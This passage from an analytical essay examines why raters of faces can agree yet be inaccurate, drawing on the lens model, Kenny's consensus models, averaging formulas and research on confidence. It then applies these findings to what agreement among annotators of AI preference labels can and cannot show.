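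In most studies each person appears in only one photograph, so raters who agree are agreeing about that picture. They might agree just as strongly on the opposite impression if they saw another picture of the same person. Using one photograph also limits accuracy. If half of the variation in average ratings comes from the choice of picture, the ratings could correlate with a stable trait at no more than about .7, even if the other half reflected the trait perfectly.

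Photographs may also contain real information about a person's passing state. In one trust-related game, raters could judge who would cooperate from pictures taken at the moment of decision, but not from pictures taken before the game. Todorov and colleagues argue that facial cues can be informative about the immediate situation and still be poor guides to lasting character.

Judgements of character from faces can look more accurate than they are when people choose their own photographs. Users of dating websites choose pictures that convey the impression they want to make, so a rater who guesses correctly may be responding to that choice of picture rather than to facial features. Measurements of the face can also be unreliable. Some researchers have proposed that men with wide faces are more aggressive and less cooperative, but the ratio of facial width to height changes with expression and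 head tilt, and several attempts to replicate the link with aggression have failed.

To account for variation between photographs, Collova, Sutherland and colleagues (2020), in *Adults' facial impressions of children's niceness, but not shyness, show modest accuracy*, used five everyday photographs of each of 86 children aged 4 to 11. Adult strangers' ratings of niceness agreed modestly with parents' reports of the children's behaviour, whether the pictures appeared separately or together. Their ratings of shyness showed no agreement with the parents' reports. The niceness result suggests that some accuracy can survive changes of photograph. However, the parents supplied both the pictures and the reports, and those who think of their child as nice may also choose pictures in which the child looks happy.

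### When appearance affects the criterion

Impressions from faces predict some important outcomes quite well. Candidates who look competent win more elections, and competent-looking chief executives earn more. In experiments, participants are more likely to find untrustworthy-looking defendants guilty, even on weaker evidence. These results don't show that the impressions are correct, because voters, company boards and jurors also see the faces and may be influenced by the same impressions.

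Suppose that an outcome depends on the following:

outcome = a × true quality + b × impression + everything else.

If all the variables are on a standard scale, and the impression is unrelated to the true quality and to anything else that affects the outcome, then the correlation between the impression and the outcome is b, the impression's weight in the outcome. For example, if appearance had a weight of .3 in sentencing, impressions would correlate at .3 with the sentences, even if the impressions carried no information about what the defendants had done.

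Several findings that Todorov and colleagues review fit this explanation. Candidates' looks seem to influence mainly voters who know little about politics and watch a lot of television. Companies with competent-looking chief executives make higher profits, but they were already more profitable when they hired those executives. Once researchers take past profits into account, these executives perform no better than others.

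Parents' reports and the self-ratings in the 1988 classroom studies could have a similar problem. The anonymous trust game and the cheating test are much better in this respect, because the receivers in Zurich chose what to return without anyone seeing their faces, and the students thought they were alone.

Appearance could still have affected how these people behaved by shaping their earlier lives, as in the self-fulfilling process that Slepian and Ames propose. The impression would then be accurate, but only because people had acted on it. In sentencing, by contrast, appearance changes the punishment without making the defendant any guiltier.

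Criminal convictions are therefore a doubtful test of whether people can recognise criminals. Someone whose face fits the stereotype of a criminal is more likely to be picked out of a police line-up, and so to be tried. This bias should make raters seem more accurate than they are, because the faces that look guilty to them will also have looked guilty to witnesses and jurors. Even with this possible advantage, the raters in the studies of executives and soldiers could not reliably tell the convicted men from the others.

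## How can many raters agree and still be wrong?

Raters can agree and still be wrong because agreement depends only on how they use cues, while accuracy also depends on what the cues predict. If everyone trusts people with a slight smile, their ratings will match whether or not smiling people are honest. Psychologists have formalized this in a model with almost the same equation for agreement as for accuracy.

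### The lens model

People usually can't observe the quality they want to judge. A rater can't see honesty in a photograph, only cues such as a smile, low brows or neat clothing. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model treats these cues as a lens between the hidden quality and the judgement.

Cue validity is separate from cue use because it describes the targets rather than the raters. Researchers can therefore measure cue use without knowing anything about the quality being judged.

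Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgement in 1955. In *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe one of his examples. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots. Hammond had the patients' IQ scores, so he could compare the cues that predicted IQ with the cues each clinician used. Some clinicians relied on cues that didn't predict IQ, and others neglected cues that did.

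### The equation for accuracy

Suppose a researcher has measured the cues for a set of targets and also knows the true quality of each. She can fit two linear regressions, one predicting the quality from the cues and one predicting a rater's judgements from the same cues. Each regression produces a weighted sum of the cues and a residual, which is whatever the weighted sum fails to predict. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) give the lens model equation that connects them:

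ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²)).

- ra is accuracy, the correlation between the rater's judgements and the quality.
- Re is the predictability of the world, the correlation between the quality and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
- Rs is the rater's consistency, the correlation between her judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. This weighted sum is her cue policy.
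- G is how well her policy fits the world, the correlation between the two weighted sums.
- C is the correlation between the two residuals. It is above zero if, for example, she uses a valid cue that the researcher did not measure.

The equation follows from putting the quality and the judgements on a standard scale, so that each has a standard deviation of 1. The part of the quality that the cues predict then has a standard deviation of Re, and its residual has one of √(1 − Re²). The same is true of the judgements, with Rs in place of Re. Regression residuals do not correlate with the cues, so the correlation between the quality and the judgements comes only from the relationship between their predicted parts, which contributes G·Re·Rs, and the relationship between their residuals, which contributes the rest.

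C is usually small. If it is zero, accuracy is the product of G, Re and Rs, and cannot exceed any of them. A consistent rater can therefore fail for two different reasons. If Re is low, the photographs contain little information about honesty and nobody could do well. If G is low, the information is there but the rater relies on the wrong cues. The correlation of .06 between trustworthiness ratings and cheating is compatible with either explanation. The difference matters in practice because training might teach raters to use better cues, but it can't add information to the photographs.

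People often judge well from cues. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 tasks in 78 papers and found a mean accuracy of .55, with means of .79 for predictability, .80 for consistency and .81 for fit. But those tasks were probably easier than reading faces. Researchers often told participants the values of the cues, and some gave them feedback over many trials. Fit averaged .88 in tasks with two or three cues and .71 in tasks with more. A face has far more than three cues, and people rarely find out whether a stranger they distrusted was honest.

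### The equation for agreement

If the judgements of a second rater take the place of the quality, the same derivation gives an equation for agreement:

r12 = G12·R1·R2 + C12·√((1 − R1²)(1 − R2²)).

Here r12 is the correlation between the two raters' judgements, R1 and R2 are their consistencies, G12 is the correlation between their cue policies, and C12 is the correlation between their residuals. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, omit the residual term, which they consider small enough to ignore.

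Neither the quality nor any cue's validity appears in this equation, so researchers can study agreement without a criterion. In another of Hammond's examples, clinicians used psychological tests to predict how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. Nobody had an objective measure of the patients' responses, but Hammond could still compare the policies of a medic and a psychologist.

An invented example shows how much agreement and accuracy can differ. Two raters judge honesty from photographs. Both rely only on how much a person smiles, so G12 is 1, and both have a consistency of .8. They judge a group of students and then a group of job applicants, who have more reason to put on a smile. Smiling and neat clothing are the only valid cues, and they are uncorrelated.

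| | Students | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of smiling with honesty | .40 | .05 |
| Correlation of neat clothing with honesty | .30 | .50 |
| Predictability from both cues (Re) | .50 | .50 |
| Fit of the raters' policy (G) | .80 | .10 |
| Agreement between the raters | .64 | .64 |
| Accuracy of each rater | .32 | .04 |

Agreement is 1 × .8 × .8 in both groups. Accuracy is .8 × .5 × .8 for the students and .1 × .5 × .8 for the applicants. The raters do the same thing in both cases, and nothing in their ratings would reveal that they were less accurate for the applicants. Perfect weighting of the cues would not help if the cues were poor. If the two cues together predicted honesty at only .05, a rater who weighted them ideally would still have an accuracy of .04.

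Raters can also agree without using the same cue. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the correlation between judges as a function of five factors and found that correlation among the cues was central. Suppose one rater looks at the mouth and another at the cheeks, which rise when people smile. If these cues correlate at .9, then G12 is .9 and the raters agree at .58, although they would give different reasons. Raters' different reasons are therefore weak evidence that they judged independently when the features they used are correlated.

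Ignoring the residual term is riskier for faces than for most tasks, because no researcher can list every feature of a face. If both raters respond to a feature the researcher left out, C12 will be positive and they will agree more than their measured policies imply. Karelaia and Hogarth found a similar pattern for accuracy, where C averaged .13 when participants had to find the cues themselves and .03 when researchers supplied them. Agreement that the measured cues can't explain could equally come from a valid cue the researcher missed or from another misleading one.

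The two equations also show what an organisation gains by making its assessors more consistent. If both raters in the example raised their consistency from .8 to .9, their agreement would rise from .64 to .81. Their accuracy would rise from .32 to .36 for the students, but only from .04 to .045 for the applicants. Doherty and colleagues wrote their paper as a commentary on *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book about unwanted variability in judgements, and point out that nothing in the book corresponds to G.

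### Kenny's models of first impressions

David Kenny reaches a similar conclusion without measuring any cues. His 1991 weighted average model treats an impression as an average of what a rater has seen of someone. *Interpersonal Perception and Metaperception in Nonoverlapping Social Groups* (Malloy, Albright and colleagues, 1997) lists six things that determine agreement in the model: how many of the person's acts the raters have seen, how many of those acts they saw in common, whether they interpret them alike, how consistently the person behaves, what else they know (such as the person's appearance), and whether they talk to each other. Only consistency is a property of the person's behaviour. Strangers have seen no acts, so they can agree only by interpreting the same appearance in the same way.

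To test how much different groups agree about the same person, Malloy and colleagues had three relatives, three friends and three coworkers rate each of 31 people. Raters from different groups had never met. Members of the same group agreed reliably with one another, but agreement between groups was weaker. Some of what relatives or coworkers agree on therefore seems to be specific to their group. Those judgments could still be accurate, because people may behave differently at home and at work.

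The PERSON model, which Kenny published in 2004 and later revised, replaces the correlations of the earlier model with variances. At first sight a rater has only appearance to go on. The model divides the variance in impressions of appearance into a part S that raters share (for "stereotype") and a part R that is private to each rater (for "residual"). Kenny (2021) sets S at 4 and R at 16, so that

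consensus at first sight = S/(S + R) = 4/20 = .20.

The model has a term for the correlation between the shared stereotype and the target's personality, which Kenny calls m, or the kernel of truth. The formula for agreement doesn't include m, so strangers agree at .20 whether m is .36, zero or negative. But the accuracy of a single rater is m × √.20, which is .16 if m is .36 and zero if m is zero.

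As raters get to know a person, their agreement rises towards P/(P + O), where P is the variance due to personality (set at 1) and O is the variance due to each rater's private opinion of the person (set at 1.5). The limit is .40, and agreement reaches .35 after only 26 acts. With the same values, the correlation between one rater's impression and personality rises from .16 to √.40, or .63. If m were zero, this correlation would rise from 0 to .63, but agreement would start and end at the same levels as before.

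The .63 depends on an unusual definition of personality. Kenny (2024), in his *Glossary*, defines it as the average of how all possible perceivers would evaluate all of a person's possible acts. If everyone misread a stern manner as dishonesty, that misreading would count as part of the person's personality. Accuracy is lower when measured against outside criteria. Kenny (2022), in *Interpersonal Perception*, uses two studies of people who knew each other well to estimate the accuracy of one rater at .32.

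### What the kernel of truth rests on

Kenny estimates m, which he describes as the correlation of aggregated judgements with the truth, at .36. This fits two accuracy figures in his book, .16 for one person's first impression and .35 for the average impression. In this research, the "truth" is the target's self-rating, ratings by people who know the target, or the target's behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from raters who saw people in the same room or in short videos, so they could use clothing, posture, movement and sometimes speech. Kenny (2021) considers a 1993 study of unacquainted women the strongest foundation. The women rated one another before they had spoken, and those who looked extraverted later talked and gestured more.

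That is good evidence that judgments of extraversion are partly accurate. It is much weaker evidence about judgments of honesty from photographs, where .36 is probably far too high, given that Foo and colleagues found .14 in their meta-analysis.

Some of the .36 may also reflect agreement rather than accuracy. Kenny gives the example of someone who wrongly believes he is athletic and dresses accordingly, so strangers make the same mistake and his self-rating appears to confirm their ratings. He also reports an objection by the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who argued that any measure of the truth about a person is itself somebody's perception, and that all accuracy is therefore a form of consensus. This objection is a serious problem for self-ratings and ratings by friends, but much less of a problem for a measure like the number of minutes a woman spends talking.

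Kenny rejects Todorov and colleagues' criticisms of this research. He finds any validity impressive when raters know so little. He also points out that in many of the studies raters saw the targets in person, so nobody could have selected flattering or unflattering photographs. Both replies are reasonable, but they mainly support the accuracy of first impressions made in person. They don't show that raters can judge honesty from a still photograph.

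### What averaging does to a shared mistake

Because averaging cancels individual errors but not shared ones, it can raise accuracy only so far. Suppose that two raters' scores correlate at r, and that only the shared part of the ratings has anything to do with the criterion, with which it correlates at ρ. On a standard scale, each rating has a covariance of ρ√r with the criterion, and averaging leaves this unchanged. But averaging shrinks the variance of the ratings from 1 to r + (1 − r)/k, where k is the number of raters. The accuracy of the average is therefore

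ρ√r / √(r + (1 − r)/k) = ρ × √reliability,

where the reliability is the one from the Spearman-Brown formula. The table shows the result when raters correlate at .20, as they did in the cheating study, for a shared impression that is nearly worthless (ρ = .15) and for one that is fairly good (ρ = .60).

| Raters | Reliability of the average | Accuracy if ρ = .15 | Accuracy if ρ = .60 |
|---|---|---|---|
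| 1 | .20 | .07 | .27 |
| 10 | .71 | .13 | .51 |
| 50 | .93 | .14 | .58 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .15 | .60 |

In both cases, the average of fifty raters is about twice as accurate as a single rater, so averaging is worthwhile. But most of the gain comes from the first ten raters, and accuracy never exceeds ρ. No one could tell from the reliability alone which of the last two columns applied.

In the lens model, averaging brings consistency closer to 1. If the raters share a policy and their residuals are unrelated, ρ equals G·Re. For the invented raters who looked only at smiles, averaging could raise accuracy from .32 to at most .40 for the students, and from .04 to at most .05 for the job applicants.

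Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which averaging made real judgements more consistent. In it, 16 managers of insurance agencies judged 200 job candidates from files with 66 cues each. The managers' consistency ranged from .45 to .70, while that of their average judgement was .74. The average therefore followed a policy more closely than any individual manager did, but these figures don't measure whether the policy picked out good employees.

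Karelaia and Hogarth's results indicate roughly how much accuracy judges lose by being inconsistent. They calculated what would happen if each judge were replaced by a statistical model of that judge's own policy, which applies the same weights every time. Mean accuracy would rise from .55 to .64, a useful improvement, but in tasks where people's policies already fitted the world well.

The formula assumes that the private part of each rating is unrelated to the criterion. If raters have different pieces of correct information, averaging combines them and can do better than ρ. Majority voting on preference labels is limited in a similar way, since it can correct one annotator's mistake but not a preference for the wrong answer that most annotators share.

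### Why accurate raters have to agree

Although agreement doesn't make raters accurate, a large group of raters can't be accurate individually without agreeing. Let v be the mean accuracy of the individual raters and r the mean correlation between pairs of them, with everyone's ratings on a standard scale. The average rating then has a covariance of v with the criterion and a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Its correlation with the criterion is v divided by the square root of that variance. No correlation can exceed 1, so

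v ≤ √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k).

For a large group, the limit is close to √r. Fifty raters whose ratings are uncorrelated can have a mean accuracy of at most .14. The limit rises to .46 if they correlate at .20, and to .80 if they correlate at .64. Conversely, fifty raters with a mean accuracy of .9 must correlate at .81 or more.

The inequality sets a maximum for accuracy but no minimum above zero. Raters who agree perfectly may have an accuracy of 1 or of 0. Agreement is therefore necessary for the members of a large group to be accurate, but not sufficient. In the cheating study, a correlation of .20 between raters allowed a mean accuracy of up to .46, but the actual mean was .00.

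The limit applies to individual raters, not to their average. Suppose a quality is the sum of two unrelated and equally important parts, and one rater sees only the first part and another only the second, each perfectly. Their ratings are uncorrelated and each has an accuracy of .71, but their average is perfectly accurate, so it would be a mistake to discard their judgements because they disagree. But this requires raters who know different things, which is less likely when they have all looked at the same photograph.

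In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) looked for a relationship between agreement and accuracy among experts. He used 40 panels of at least ten experts, who had estimated quantities in their own fields for which the true values were available. Each expert gave a best guess and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Cooke concluded that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. When the experts' best guesses tended to fall on the same side of the truth, their stated uncertainty was less accurate, but the percentage errors of their averaged guesses were smaller.

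Cooke did find a clear pattern within panels. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the most accurate when the panel as a whole was accurate about its uncertainty, and the least accurate when it wasn't. He calls this hardly surprising, and some of it follows from his definition of agreement. He counted two experts as agreeing when both of their ranges contained the true value or both missed it, so in a panel where most ranges missed, an expert who agreed with the majority must have missed too. Nobody could calculate this kind of agreement without knowing the true values.

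## When is agreement evidence of accuracy?

Agreement is evidence of accuracy if raters are more likely to share valid cues than misleading ones. There are good reasons to expect this for many judgements, but it is much less clear when raters judge honesty from a photograph.

### The case for trusting consensus

Bjornsdottir, Hehman and Human (2022), in *Consensus Enables Accurate Social Judgments*, start from the theory that social perception is adaptive. If perceiving other people helps us deal with them, we should tend to notice cues that carry useful information, and raters should converge on valid cues more often than on invalid ones. The theory allows for mistakes, as long as people are right more often than wrong.

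Agreement beyond chance needs an explanation, because random errors differ from rater to rater. One possibility is that the raters have all noticed the truth. W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of someone whose parents, friends and acquaintances all consider her conscientious, and who thinks so herself. She probably is, partly because these people have seen her in different situations, and a cue that misled them all would have to be present in all those situations. Agreement among strangers who look at the same photograph is weaker evidence, because they all see the same cues and one smile can mislead them all.

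### A test with half a million judgements

To test the theory, Bjornsdottir and colleagues combined 58 studies from 45 data sets, in which 4,162 raters made 497,780 judgements of 3,847 targets, mostly from photographs. The judgements covered 24 attributes, including personality traits, social class, health and political affiliation. The criterion was usually what the targets reported about themselves. Consensus, the share of variation due to differences between targets, averaged .13 and ranged from .03 to .71. The researchers tested whether judgements followed the criterion more closely in studies with more consensus.

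They did, as the slopes in this table show. A slope is how much the judgement changes for each unit of change in the true attribute, and "high" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below average consensus.

| Type of judgement | Slope at high consensus | Slope at low consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous ratings | .069 | .008 |
| Binary choices | 1.08 | −.24 |

The two rows are on different scales. For binary choices, such as rich or poor, the slope is a change in log odds. A one-unit increase in the true attribute multiplied the odds of the matching judgement by about 2.9 at high consensus and by about 0.8 at low consensus.

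The −.24 probably comes from fitting a straight line, although it seems to imply that raters who disagree do worse than chance. Going by the consensus figures that Bjornsdottir and colleagues list for each study, one standard deviation below the mean is a consensus of about zero, but none of the 15 binary studies had a consensus below .04. The fitted slope turns negative only below about .06, and only one binary study had a consensus that low.

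The binary result depends heavily on judgements of whether a face was male or female. Two of the three studies of these judgements had consensus values of .457 and .711, while no other binary study exceeded .158. The study with .711 used computer-generated faces, so the correct answer was presumably whatever the researchers had set in the software. People can clearly see such differences and agree about them, but we can learn very little about honesty from that agreement.

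The continuous ratings are more informative, but less precise than they look. Each study has only one value for consensus, so the 43 studies with continuous ratings provide at most 43 points for estimating how accuracy changes with consensus. Many of these points are not independent. Nine studies used the same or overlapping photographs of 189 people to test whether raters could see how far someone had adapted to a new culture, and eight came from one group of about 556 people who met face to face. The statistical model assumed that accuracy varied between studies only because of consensus, so its standard errors are probably much too small.

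A simpler explanation for part of the result is that accuracy can increase with consensus even if widely shared impressions are no more valid than others. By the averaging formula, a single rater's accuracy is ρ√r. If the shared impression had the same validity for every attribute, say ρ = .30, accuracy would still rise from .06 where raters correlate at .04 to .13 where they correlate at .20. These correlations are roughly the low and high levels of consensus in the continuous studies. The actual slope rose about eightfold rather than twofold, so validity may have risen too, but the lower slope is so close to zero that this ratio is very uncertain.

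My main doubt is about which attributes were sampled. Bjornsdottir and colleagues acknowledge that many of the studies tested judgements that were expected, on theoretical grounds, to be accurate. They name trustworthiness as an exception to their finding and leave attributes without any valid signal to future research. They suggest that higher consensus about those attributes might even go with greater inaccuracy.

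Another of their studies came closer to testing this. Hundreds of online participants judged photographs for one of six attributes, including how many siblings each person had. Faces presumably contain no information about siblings, and raters agreed very little on that attribute. This fits the theory, but raters may also have disagreed because people have no common stereotype of what an only child looks like. A harder test would use an attribute with a strong stereotype and no valid signal.

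### Agreement among people who know more

The same level of agreement is stronger evidence of accuracy when the raters know more about the target. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined personality ratings from 263 samples and compared how well raters agreed with one another and with the targets' self-ratings. All correlations below are for single raters.

| Trait | Strangers with each other | Strangers with self-rating | Friends with each other | Friends with self-rating |
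|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | .23 | .08 | .38 | .33 |
| Agreeableness | .27 | .09 | .34 | .29 |
| Openness | .30 | .12 | .43 | .37 |
| Extraversion | .40 | .22 | .46 | .40 |

Strangers are more accurate about the traits they agree on more, much as Bjornsdottir and colleagues would predict. But when different kinds of raters are compared, those who agree more can be less accurate. Strangers agreed more about extraversion (.40) than friends did about agreeableness (.34), yet the friends were more accurate (.29 against .22). Connelly and Ones suggest that strangers' agreement partly reflects common stereotypes. The comparison may somewhat overstate the friends' accuracy, because they have probably heard the target describe herself.

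Blackman and Funder (1998), in *The Effect of Information on Consensus and Accuracy in Personality Judgment*, varied the amount of information experimentally. Each of 360 raters watched a video of one of six people for 5–10, 15–20 or 25–30 minutes. Those who watched longest were more accurate than those who watched least, again with self-ratings as the criterion. The improvement was clearest for easily visible traits, such as those related to extraversion. Consensus was already fairly high after the shortest videos and did not increase with longer ones, but it became more closely related to accuracy.

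This is what we would expect if knowledge gradually replaces shared stereotypes, as in Kenny's model. A researcher who measured only agreement would have concluded that the extra twenty minutes made no difference. With only six targets, the exact pattern may not hold for other people, but *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions* also reports that accuracy rose the longer raters watched people interact. Blackman and Funder found that acquaintances who had known the targets for 14 months on average did much better than the video raters on both consensus and accuracy.

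### How much should agreement change your mind?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate this. Suppose that a quality has one conspicuous cue, which is either valid or misleading, and that raters turn out to agree. Then

odds that the cue is valid, given agreement = prior odds × P(agreement if valid) / P(agreement if misleading).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If raters agree about 60% of the qualities whose conspicuous cue is valid and 20% of those whose cue is misleading, the ratio is 3. The next table shows the probability two people should give to the cue being valid after they see raters agree, if one starts at 50% and the other at 10%.

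| Likelihood ratio | Prior of .50 | Prior of .10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | .75 | .25 |
| 1.2 | .55 | .12 |
| 1 | .50 | .10 |
| 0.5 | .33 | .05 |

With a ratio of 3, agreement is good evidence for both people that the cue is valid, but the second person should still think it is probably misleading. If raters adopt misleading cues as readily as valid ones, the ratio is 1 and neither person should change their mind. If misleading cues are easier to notice, the ratio could fall below 1, and agreement would then count against the cue.

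Agreement does not depend directly on validity, so the ratio can differ from 1 only if validity affects which cues people adopt. The most obvious way it could do so is through feedback, since people can drop a cue that keeps misleading them. An employer who sees how her recruits turn out has some chance to learn. Someone who avoids untrustworthy-looking strangers gets very little feedback, and the way villains look in films may lead everyone to adopt the same invalid cues.

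We can't learn much about this ratio from the test by Bjornsdottir and colleagues, because estimating its denominator requires many qualities with misleading cues. The cheating study allows a very small comparison. Its raters agreed about equally on trustworthiness, extraversion and intelligence, but showed signs of accuracy only on extraversion and intelligence. If these three qualities were typical, the ratio would be close to 1.

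However, agreement can make accuracy more likely even when the ratio is 1, because the raters may have no cue in common. Suppose the probabilities are .2 for a valid shared cue, .3 for a misleading one and .5 for none. High agreement rules out the last, so the other two probabilities double to .4 and .6. Raters who agreed would still be wrong more often than right, but the rise from .2 to .4 would be enough for accuracy to increase with consensus across many attributes, as Bjornsdottir and colleagues found.

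Agreement among more raters isn't necessarily stronger evidence of accuracy. Suppose ten raters judge which of two people is more honest, each is right 60% of the time, and all ten make the same choice. If their errors are independent, each vote multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the odds that they are right are about 58 to 1. If all ten choose whoever smiles more, and this rule is right 60% of the time, the odds are still only 1.5 to 1. The other nine votes add no evidence because the rule and the first vote already determine them.

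### Does confidence help?

The psychologist Asher Koriat has found that people's confidence in an answer mostly follows how popular the answer is. Raters may therefore feel no less certain when they are about to make a common mistake, so their confidence, like their agreement, is unlikely to separate valid cues from misleading ones.

In 1975, Asher Koriat asked people to match pairs of opposites in languages they didn't know with English pairs such as "beautiful" and "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, and their accuracy rose from 54% for the answers they called wild guesses to 66% for those they felt surest of. His research began with the puzzle of why people seemed to know when they were right, even about languages some of them had never heard of. A year later, he included many words for which most people chose the wrong translation. For those words, people felt surer when they chose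 the wrong answer than when they chose the right one.

*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) repeated the test with general knowledge. Forty-one students answered 105 two-choice questions, some of them deliberately misleading, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. A significant majority chose the right answer to 35 questions and the wrong answer to 13, and the other 57 had no clear majority. Confidence and correctness were positively related when the majority was right (.47, on a scale from −1 to 1) but negatively related when it was wrong (−.24), so on those 13 questions students tended to be more confident when they were mistaken. They were right only 22.9% of the time on these questions, but their confidence averaged 69.2%.

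Koriat suggests that people judge their answers partly by how easily they reach them. Students chose majority answers faster than minority ones, whether the majority was right or wrong. When they answered all the questions again, they repeated 86.4% of their majority answers and 77.1% of their minority answers. Quick, stable choices feel correct. Trusting that feeling is reasonable for ordinary questions, which most people get right, but the students had no way of knowing which questions were exceptions.

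Confidence may still be somewhat related to accuracy. Koriat matched each of the 13 questions that misled the majority with one that an equally large majority got right. Students were 15.8 points more confident in the majority answer than in the other one when the majority was right, but only 4.8 points more confident when it was wrong. However, average confidence was almost the same for both kinds of question (69.8% and 67.8%), so low confidence would have been a very poor warning that most students were wrong.

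These figures don't measure how often confidence misleads people in everyday life, because Koriat deliberately chose many difficult questions. He argues that confidence is informative only when the majority is usually right. Koriat (2011) found the same pattern for perceptual judgements, and *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat and Adiv, 2015) reviews similar evidence from other domains. The pattern also limits what groups can gain by deferring to their most confident member. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) paired people's answers after the fact and always took the more confident one. This method outperformed the better member of the pair when the majority was right but made the results worse when the majority was wrong.

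Confidence seems to be even less useful for judgments of faces. In *The Accuracy and Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions from Faces*, Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2020) asked 223 students in the Netherlands to rate photographs of 140 German women on five personality traits and say how confident they were in each rating. Prizes went to the student with the most accurate ratings and the student whose confidence best matched their accuracy. The students agreed to some extent, with differences between the faces accounting for 3% to 28% of the variation in ratings, depending on the trait and the set of photographs. But their ratings did not follow the women's self-ratings, and the students were no more accurate when they felt confident.

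In a second study, 423 Americans looked at pairs of faces and chose the more extraverted person in each. They could then bet ten coins on their choice. They were right 51.1% of the time but expected to be right 63.1% of the time. Their choices were no more accurate when they bet, and the people who bet more often were no better judges. They were also no more accurate on the pairs that more people bet on, so pooling their confidence would not have identified the pairs that people could judge accurately.

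People who bet on some pairs but not others finished with slightly more coins than chance would give them, 912.6 instead of 900. They could do this without any insight, because at 51.1% accuracy an average bet returns 10.22 coins instead of 10, and about 49 bets per person would produce a surplus of about 11 coins.

In *Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces*, the published version of this research, Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) conclude that people lack insight into how accurate their impressions are and that most overestimate their accuracy. Neither study asked about trustworthiness, and all the targets had neutral expressions. People may know better when to trust their impressions after a conversation, when they have more information to judge from.

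## What could a preference label be right or wrong about?

A preference label can be right or wrong about at least four things. Agreement among annotators can show only whether it is right about the simplest one, what people like.

The main objection to comparing preference labels with judgements of faces is that a preference may have no criterion, meaning no independent fact to check it against. Fifty raters who trusted a student because of his face could all be mistaken, since he may have kept working past the bell. But when fifty people prefer one answer to another, there may be no further fact that could show them to be wrong. Their consensus would then be what developers wanted to measure, and consensual inaccuracy would be impossible.

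Research on faces involves both kinds of question. The average rating from a large group establishes whether a student looks trustworthy, at least to people like the raters, because that depends only on their impressions of him. But whether he is trustworthy depends on what he does. In the cheating study, the ratings were a very reliable measure of who looked trustworthy but almost useless for telling who cheated.

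The objection succeeds if developers only want to know which answer people like, but they usually want to know more than that. Suppose a user asks an AI system why summers are warmer than winters. Answer A says, in three well-written paragraphs, that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. Answer B says, in two plain sentences, that the user's half of the Earth tilts towards the Sun in summer, so sunlight arrives more directly and for more hours a day. B is correct (the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January), but most annotators choose A.

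| What the label may show | Criterion | Better answer | Can agreement stand in for the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer the annotator liked | The annotator's choice when asked again | A | Yes, for what people like these annotators tend to like |
| Which answer they would prefer after reflection and with more information | Their choice after learning about the Earth's orbit | Probably B | Only if the annotators are already well informed |
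| Which answer is correct or follows the guidelines | Astronomy, or what the guidelines require | B | No |
| Which answer serves the user better afterwards | For example, whether she can later explain why Australia has summer in December | Probably B | No |

The distinctions draw on *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which separates the preferences people reveal by their choices from the preferences they would have if they were informed, and both from their interests.

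### What annotators like

Even liking is hard to measure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The 59% comes from only 29 comparisons, so it is indistinguishable from chance. These pairs were probably easier to judge than most, because the researchers had selected answers that differed substantially. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports that qualified evaluators struggled to judge complex, high-quality answers consistently.

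One label is therefore a noisy record of what one person likes. Pooling labels from many annotators removes much of the noise, and in this case what the group agrees on is what developers are trying to measure.

Annotators may also be unreliable when reporting their own preferences. In earlier experiments, people chose between two faces and then explained their choice, but the experimenter had secretly swapped the faces. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with 50 annotators choosing between AI answers. Four times each, they were asked to justify their choice but were shown the answer they had rejected. They detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One annotator chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

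This is good evidence that annotators' explanations may not reveal why they chose an answer. It is weaker evidence against the labels, because the annotators made their choices before the swap. They also couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their justifications, so some may have forgotten which one they chose. Others may have noticed and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

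### What they would prefer on reflection

An informed preference is what I would want "if I were rational and informed", in Gabriel's words. Annotators who believe that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer will agree on answer A because they share that mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they would choose if they were informed.

Reliability doesn't show how much raters knew either. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in AI answers, annotators compared the same pairs of answers with and without a label that disclosed the advertising. Annotators who saw the label knew more, but when the researchers split the data into random halves, the preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly both with the label (reliability .975) and without it (.966).

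Informed preferences are an attractive target, but someone has to decide what information to provide and how much reflection is enough. Gabriel points out that this makes the approach less purely empirical, and that a rational, well-informed person may still want something harmful. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) similarly distinguishes preferences, which depend on how we currently understand our options, from values, which are supposed to be what we really care about.

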